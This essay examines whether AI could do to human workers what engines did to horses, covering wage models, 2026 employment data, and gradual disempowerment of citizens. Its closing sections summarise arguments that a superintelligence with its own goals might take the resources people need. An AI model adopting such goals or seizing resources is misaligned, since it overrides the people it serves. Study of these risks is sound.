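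Wages may peak at different times for different workers. If some people can manage more complex tasks than others, pay collapses first for those limited to simpler tasks, while a shrinking group at the top earns more and more. Horses also peaked at different times, depending on the work they did.

### The price of a worker's replacement

Restrepo's conclusion is gentler. He assumes that a finite amount of computing power will be enough to do any job, and that the supply of computing power will grow without limit. He separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, from supplementary work, such as hospitality or the arts. Growth stalls unless bottleneck work expands, so AI eventually does every kind of it, sometimes alongside people. Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but it can't pay more than it would cost to automate.

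Wages therefore converge to the value of the computing power that would replace the worker. Suppose an accountant's daily work takes computing power that could produce $300 of output elsewhere. The accountant then earns $300 a day. If AI came to need half as much computing power for accounting alone, the accountant's pay would fall by about half. If it needed half as much for every task, each unit of computing power would produce twice as much and the pay would stay the same.

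The labour share still goes to zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Eight billion brains would add at most about 10^28, a negligible part of the total.

Restrepo concludes that average wages end up higher than before AGI, whereas Korinek and Suh describe a collapse. Much of the difference comes from the starting point, because Restrepo compares AGI with an economy that has no computing power. Similarly, in the example with ten units of capital, the wage is 1 both before any automation and after labour stops being scarce. In between, workers earn a premium because machines are plentiful but can't yet do everything, and they later lose it. People today already earn some of that premium, so they have more to lose than Restrepo's comparison implies.

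His result would not hold if AI remained unable to do some bottleneck work, because the people who did that work would become ever more valuable. It also concerns the distant future. In a discussion of the paper on Empiricrafting, an economics newsletter, one participant doubted that such long-run limits are very informative about the next hundred years.

Restrepo finds that wages adjust gradually if computing power limits automation. If the obstacle is that nobody yet knows how to automate a task, a breakthrough can suddenly cut the pay of the people who do it.

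### Was the horse's decline sudden?

In his 2025 talk *Horses*, Andy Jones argues that steady progress in machines leads to sudden replacement. Jones was one of the first researchers at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. He says engines improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries, and then 90% of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

His second example is chess, in which computers gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale for 40 years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. These figures don't quite fit together, because going from 90% to 10% takes a swing of about 760 Elo points, which would take 15 years at 50 points a year. Still, a steady gain in rating can turn a likely loss into a likely win within a small part of the history of computer chess.

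The third example is Jones's own job. In 2024, he and other long-serving staff answered about 4,000 questions a month from new employees. Claude began to answer some of them that December, and within six months Jones was getting 80% fewer questions. By then Claude was answering 30,000 a month, at about a thousandth of the cost. The lower cost greatly increased the demand for answers, much as canals increased the demand for transport, but this time the machine did the extra work. Still, answering questions was only part of Jones's job. The example shows how fast one task can move from people to AI at a company that builds AI, and most employers will probably be slower.

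The history of horses doesn't support the word "sudden" for the country as a whole. Tractors needed about forty years to take over the pulling work on American farms. They became able to do the horse's jobs one at a time, so there was no single moment when engines became equivalent to horses. The steam engines that account for most of Jones's two centuries were never general substitutes for horses. The change was very fast only in some places, such as the coach route between Liverpool and Manchester.

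Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) explain in *Organizing Intelligence* how displacement can be gradual in one setting and abrupt in another. In their model, people and AI agents have skills at particular tasks and a separate ability to coordinate with others. Their example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators.

When people and AI work in the same firm, the number of coders and writers falls smoothly from 4.58 to zero as AI's task skill rises from 3 to 3.3 on the model's scale (the model allows fractions of a worker). But if AI gets better at coordination, firms made up entirely of AI agents can undercut firms made up of people. At a coordination level of about 0.85, the human firms close and the number of employed coders and writers drops at once from twelve to zero.

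Horses faced both kinds of competition. Many American farms kept horses alongside a tractor, while the Liverpool coaches competed with a business that didn't need horses on the route.

Imas and colleagues stress that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts. The drop is sudden only relative to gains in AI's abilities. How many years it would take depends on how fast those abilities improve and how quickly new firms can grow. For now, AI agents coordinate badly. In tests the authors cite, multi-agent systems failed on 41–87% of tasks. That makes gradual replacement inside existing firms more likely in the near term than a wave of all-AI competitors.

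### What the 2026 data can show

Pay could fall before anyone loses a job. In another example from Imas and colleagues, AI is about as capable as the average worker. All fourteen people stay employed, but coders' and writers' pay drops by 30%. The pattern in American data up to mid-2026 is closer to the reverse, with changes in employment but not in base pay.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Brynjolfsson also co-wrote the 2015 essay on horses. Total employment in their sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses, in line with earlier work by Gimbel and colleagues and by Eckhardt and Goldschlag.

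Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the occupations more exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed group was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more, and the declines were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them.

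Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they control for education, some of the trends began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have also found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

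The decline of the horse also began with the young. On American farms, the number of horses and mules aged three and over kept growing for five years after the total peaked, so the number of younger animals must already have been falling. Weak hiring of young workers is therefore the kind of early sign to expect before a peak. But hiring would look much the same if AI were only changing which jobs people start in, or if employers had become cautious for other reasons.

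Aggregate figures can't yet settle the matter. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles I. Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, models three paths to 2030. All three start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Muted effects so far are therefore consistent with either a small change or the beginning of a very large one.

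Even on the extreme path, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI. But in management, professional, sales and office jobs it is 11.5% lower, and slightly below its 2026 level, so pay in those jobs would have peaked while the overall average was still rising. Other workers earn about a third more than they would without AI, but the model covers only cognitive work, and capable robots could make their outlook worse.

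High wages and full employment are poor evidence that a peak is far off, since in Korinek and Suh's example wages rise fastest shortly before they collapse. The labour share is an earlier warning sign. It drops from 99% to 84% as the share of tasks done by machines rises from 70% to 82%, while wages are still rising by half. On the extreme path to 2030, it falls from 60% to 45%. A small decline would be harder to interpret, because the American labour share fell by more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, mostly before AI could do much work.

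## Whether owning, voting and revolting would still protect people

Unlike horses, people whose work had lost its value could still own capital, vote and revolt. Brynjolfsson and McAfee end their 2015 essay with these differences, and expect them to matter more as income from work shrinks. Critics reply that these protections depend on people being needed.

### What people have that horses lacked

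Ownership is the most direct protection, because whoever owns a robot gets the income it earns. Brynjolfsson and McAfee point out that people own all the private wealth in capitalist countries, partly through retirement funds, so they could use the income from machines to replace lost wages.

But most people own very little. The essay quotes the economist Thomas Piketty, who found that the poorer half of every known society has generally owned little more than 5% of its wealth. The bank Credit Suisse estimated that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014.

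Brynjolfsson and McAfee therefore suggest a "robot dividend", which would give many more people a share of the income from machines. Their model is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has received part of the state's oil revenue since 1976 and pays eligible residents a dividend each October. In 2014 it paid $1,884, or about $5 a day. A robot dividend would have to be many times larger to replace wages.

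Alaskans approved the fund by two to one, which is the essay's main example of what voting can do. Voters also influence the minimum wage and could restrict technologies that destroy jobs. Unlike horses, which in the essay's account accepted their fate without protest, people could revolt if governments ignored them, as Greeks did against austerity.

All this describes what people could do with political power, and assumes that they would still have it.

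### Why it matters to be needed

The computer scientist David Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, in August 2025 that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He said that even North Korea's government has to feed its farmers and soldiers.

"Gradual Disempowerment", a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Duvenaud and others, argues that people could lose control of their civilization even if no AI ever rebelled. States and markets serve people partly because they depend on people's labour, taxes and military service. If AI supplied all of these, a government could stay rich and well defended without educating its citizens or listening to them. Governments that kept spending on people might also fall behind those that didn't.

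As evidence, Duvenaud cites researcher Allan Dafoe's account of why Prussia began to educate ordinary people in the 1700s. Armies with muskets were becoming more effective than older ones, and they needed educated soldiers. The elites disliked the change, but military competition forced it on them. Duvenaud thinks the process could reverse. It might, but people can come to value a right for reasons unrelated to why they first got it.

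Revolt looks like the most fragile of the three protections. Today, anyone who stages a coup has to persuade many soldiers to go along. With a robot army, controlling the software might be enough. Protesters would have less leverage too. Canadian truckers who opposed a vaccine requirement drove to the capital and honked for weeks, but if trucks drive themselves, people won't have trucks to block roads with.

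Duvenaud also expects unemployed citizens to have more time for politics, and more reason to take part if their whole income comes from the government. He fears governments would respond by restricting protest, since they would no longer need people to move freely to keep the economy running.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations have two incentives to look after ordinary people: people bring in taxes or profits, and people can threaten the organisations' hold on power. A state that taxes workers gains when they become more productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads, courts and a safety net.

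AGI would remove most of that return. Governments would get their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI, and spending on people would no longer increase it. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would have less reason to fund schools. People without wages would also find it harder to press their demands, which would make further cuts easier.

Drago and Laine take the name from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. The Democratic Republic of Congo has an estimated $24 trillion of untapped minerals, yet about 73.5% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. AGI could be worse than oil. An oil state needs some workers, and it has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. AGI wouldn't run out, and it could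 also staff the other industries, the army and the civil service.

One early sign would be a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

But Norway shows that a government can live partly on oil and still treat its people very well. Its oil fund is worth $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to good government, since it was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. They also cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil but strong democracies did not. This pattern, which Alaska also fits, is encouraging for countries that are democratic when AGI arrives.

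Autocracies also differ from one another. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. If they are right, the ability to revolt helped save many lives in Oman, which strongly supports Brynjolfsson and McAfee's point. Drago and Laine answer that AI surveillance could detect nearly every serious threat to a regime, and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising. A ruler who had made concessions out of fear could then withdraw them.

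Their remedies are to "avert, diffuse and democratize". Averting means building defences against AI-related catastrophes, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because a catastrophe would increase pressure to let a few people control AI. Diffusing means spreading AI that makes people more productive, and later AI that individuals control. Democratizing means tying institutions more closely to the public before the incentives change.

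Drago and Laine accept that people will eventually find it hard to compete with AI even with better tools. Their plan therefore depends in the long run on broad ownership and control of AI, much as the robot dividend does. It also resembles that of Workshop Labs, the company they founded, which intends to train a personal AI on each customer's data and let the customer keep what the AI earns. Duvenaud advises the company but expects the value of such data to fall towards zero in the long term. He also worries that making digital copies of workers could speed up their replacement.

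### Losing influence while getting richer

Duvenaud accepts that, in principle, comparative advantage always leaves people some profitable trade, but argues that transaction costs (the trouble and expense of dealing with a worker) can exceed the gains. Few employers would want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, and letting a human surgeon operate might one day seem just as irresponsible. If a person's work adds $5 an hour but checking and correcting it costs $8, the firm loses money even if the person works for nothing. This argument goes further than the claim that wages could fall below subsistence, because there might be no wage at which a firm would hire the person.

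People without jobs needn't be poor, however. Duvenaud expects AI to make goods and services much cheaper and better at first, and thinks people could live in luxury for a long time while having little influence. He and his co-authors describe a relative loss, in which the human share of wealth and power shrinks. This differs from an absolute loss, in which people would have less than before, or too little to live on.

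People can become much richer while their share of total wealth shrinks. Suppose they own everything at the start, but their wealth then grows by 5% a year while total wealth grows by 10%. After a century, they are about 130 times richer but own less than 1% of the total. The rest might belong to AIs with legal rights or to institutions that are no longer accountable to people.

For most goods, that shrinking share would do no harm. Land is different because its supply is fixed. If land rents make up 10% of all income, a group that receives 1% of income could rent only a tenth of the land, even if it spent all its income on rent. People who still owned land would collect the rent on it, so people's long-run security depends on what they own as well as how much.

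The researcher Tom Davidson replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that the economic part of the argument is "unconvincing as stated". He argues that people would lose their wages, but some would still earn a large income from their capital, which superhuman AI could invest for them. This is a good answer for people who own capital, but Davidson expects them to be a small fraction of humanity. Everyone else would depend on the owners' generosity or on the state.

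Duvenaud doubts that even the owners would be safe. Before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land and had the best political connections, but other people captured most of the new wealth. He believes the aristocrats ended up slightly poorer in absolute terms. When he gave the interview, ordinary savers couldn't buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI because both companies were private. Listing them on the stock market would remove that obstacle, but people who understood little about the AI economy might still miss its best investments.

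The aristocrats' history also supports a more relaxed view. Everyone else gained enormously as the aristocrats declined, and losing their dominance didn't leave them destitute. Many would consider it a good outcome if people fared no worse than the aristocrats did.

Duvenaud worries more about a later stage, when the machine economy has grown so much that land or energy becomes scarce. Ordinary taxes could then put pressure on people. Property taxes already push some older people out of houses that are larger than they need, and AI could make the land under every house far more valuable.

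Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud, objected that the Earth is a tiny part of the solar system, so AIs could leave people a generous share of it while giving up little. Duvenaud replied that someone would have to make that promise and enforce it. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. A single government might protect the forest, but without one, whoever lives next to it always has a reason to take a little more.

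### Citizens who don't work, and AI that works for them

Pensioners keep their rights without working. They vote, own property and receive an income, often for decades. Children and many disabled people also have legal protection without having to earn it, so rights don't depend on what each person produces.

These protections could still depend on what people produce as a group. Pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves and whose taxes help pay for pensions. No modern country has had a population in which almost nobody was needed. AGI would make generous pensions easier to afford, but a government that didn't need its people would have less to lose by cutting pensions.

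Established habits would slow any decline. Wiblin doubted that Britain would quickly become an autocracy if its people were no longer needed, and Duvenaud agreed that support for democracy would more likely weaken over time. It is also uncertain whether competition between countries would force them to neglect their citizens. At a conference Duvenaud helped to organise, one speaker argued that rivalry between states limits what they can spend on welfare. Another participant responded with a model in which two rival powers could keep spending heavily on welfare.

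Duvenaud thinks the best reason for hope is aligned AI, which faithfully serves its users. It could warn citizens about policies that threaten their rights and help them organise. But people can see a danger coming and still fail to act together, as Europeans did before the First World War. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a discussion on LessWrong, asks whether states would be better at ending an arms race if each had an AGI diplomat. They might reach a deal or just make more sophisticated threats. Governments may also refuse to let the public have AI that is good at organising protests.

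Duvenaud estimates a 70–80% chance that almost everything he values will be destroyed by 2100. He says his estimate would be only 5–10% if he considered a flourishing world of competing AIs valuable in itself. Much of his pessimism therefore comes from what he thinks is worth preserving, and people who agree with him about what will happen could reasonably disagree about how bad it would be.

### From losing work to dying out

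Drago and Laine argue from the example of oil states, and Duvenaud argues from aristocrats, armies and monkeys. Their arguments have the same structure as the peak horse analogy but don't depend on horses. Matthew Lowenstein, a historian at the Hoover Institution, uses the horse comparison itself and extends it from wages to survival.

His working paper on the obsolescence of the horse concerns superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argues that keeping a creature you no longer need has a high opportunity cost, because its land and food could be put to other uses. People were fond of horses, but not enough to keep using huge areas of land to feed them. A farmer who replaced a horse could sell the crops it would have eaten. Similarly, a superintelligence with its own goals could take the resources people need without any hostility towards them.

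Lowenstein argues that neither trade nor competition between AIs would probably save people. Competition between farmers, for example, did not save horses, because a farmer who kept them after tractors became cheaper was at a disadvantage. He concludes that governments and companies should consider dramatically slowing AI development or stopping it.

*But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar argument. Most remaining horses survive because people like them, and there would be even fewer if people could buy artificial horses that were cheaper and more lovable. Humanity would survive alongside a superintelligence only if the superintelligence found people useful or cared about them for their own sake. According to the supplement, neither is likely if companies rush to build one.

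These arguments about survival assume not only that people lose their work, but also that AI has its own goals and enough power to take what it wants. The history of horses shows what can happen to a dependent species when its keepers no longer need it, but it is not evidence that AI would become humanity's keeper.

The comparison is also weak on population. Employers don't control human births as owners controlled the breeding of horses, so the collapse in horse numbers doesn't show what would happen to the human population. A basic income could give governments some of the control over reproduction that horse owners had. Wiblin suggested that a country paying one to every person would probably have to limit births, since each child would add to the cost without adding to output, and Duvenaud agreed.

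Horses also never had any power to lose, so a farmer could get rid of one without changing a law, winning an election or putting down a revolt. People will begin the AGI era with property, votes and control of the armed forces, and the history of horses can't show how long those advantages would last. Norway, Oman and the English aristocracy are better evidence, although in all three cases people were still doing the work.
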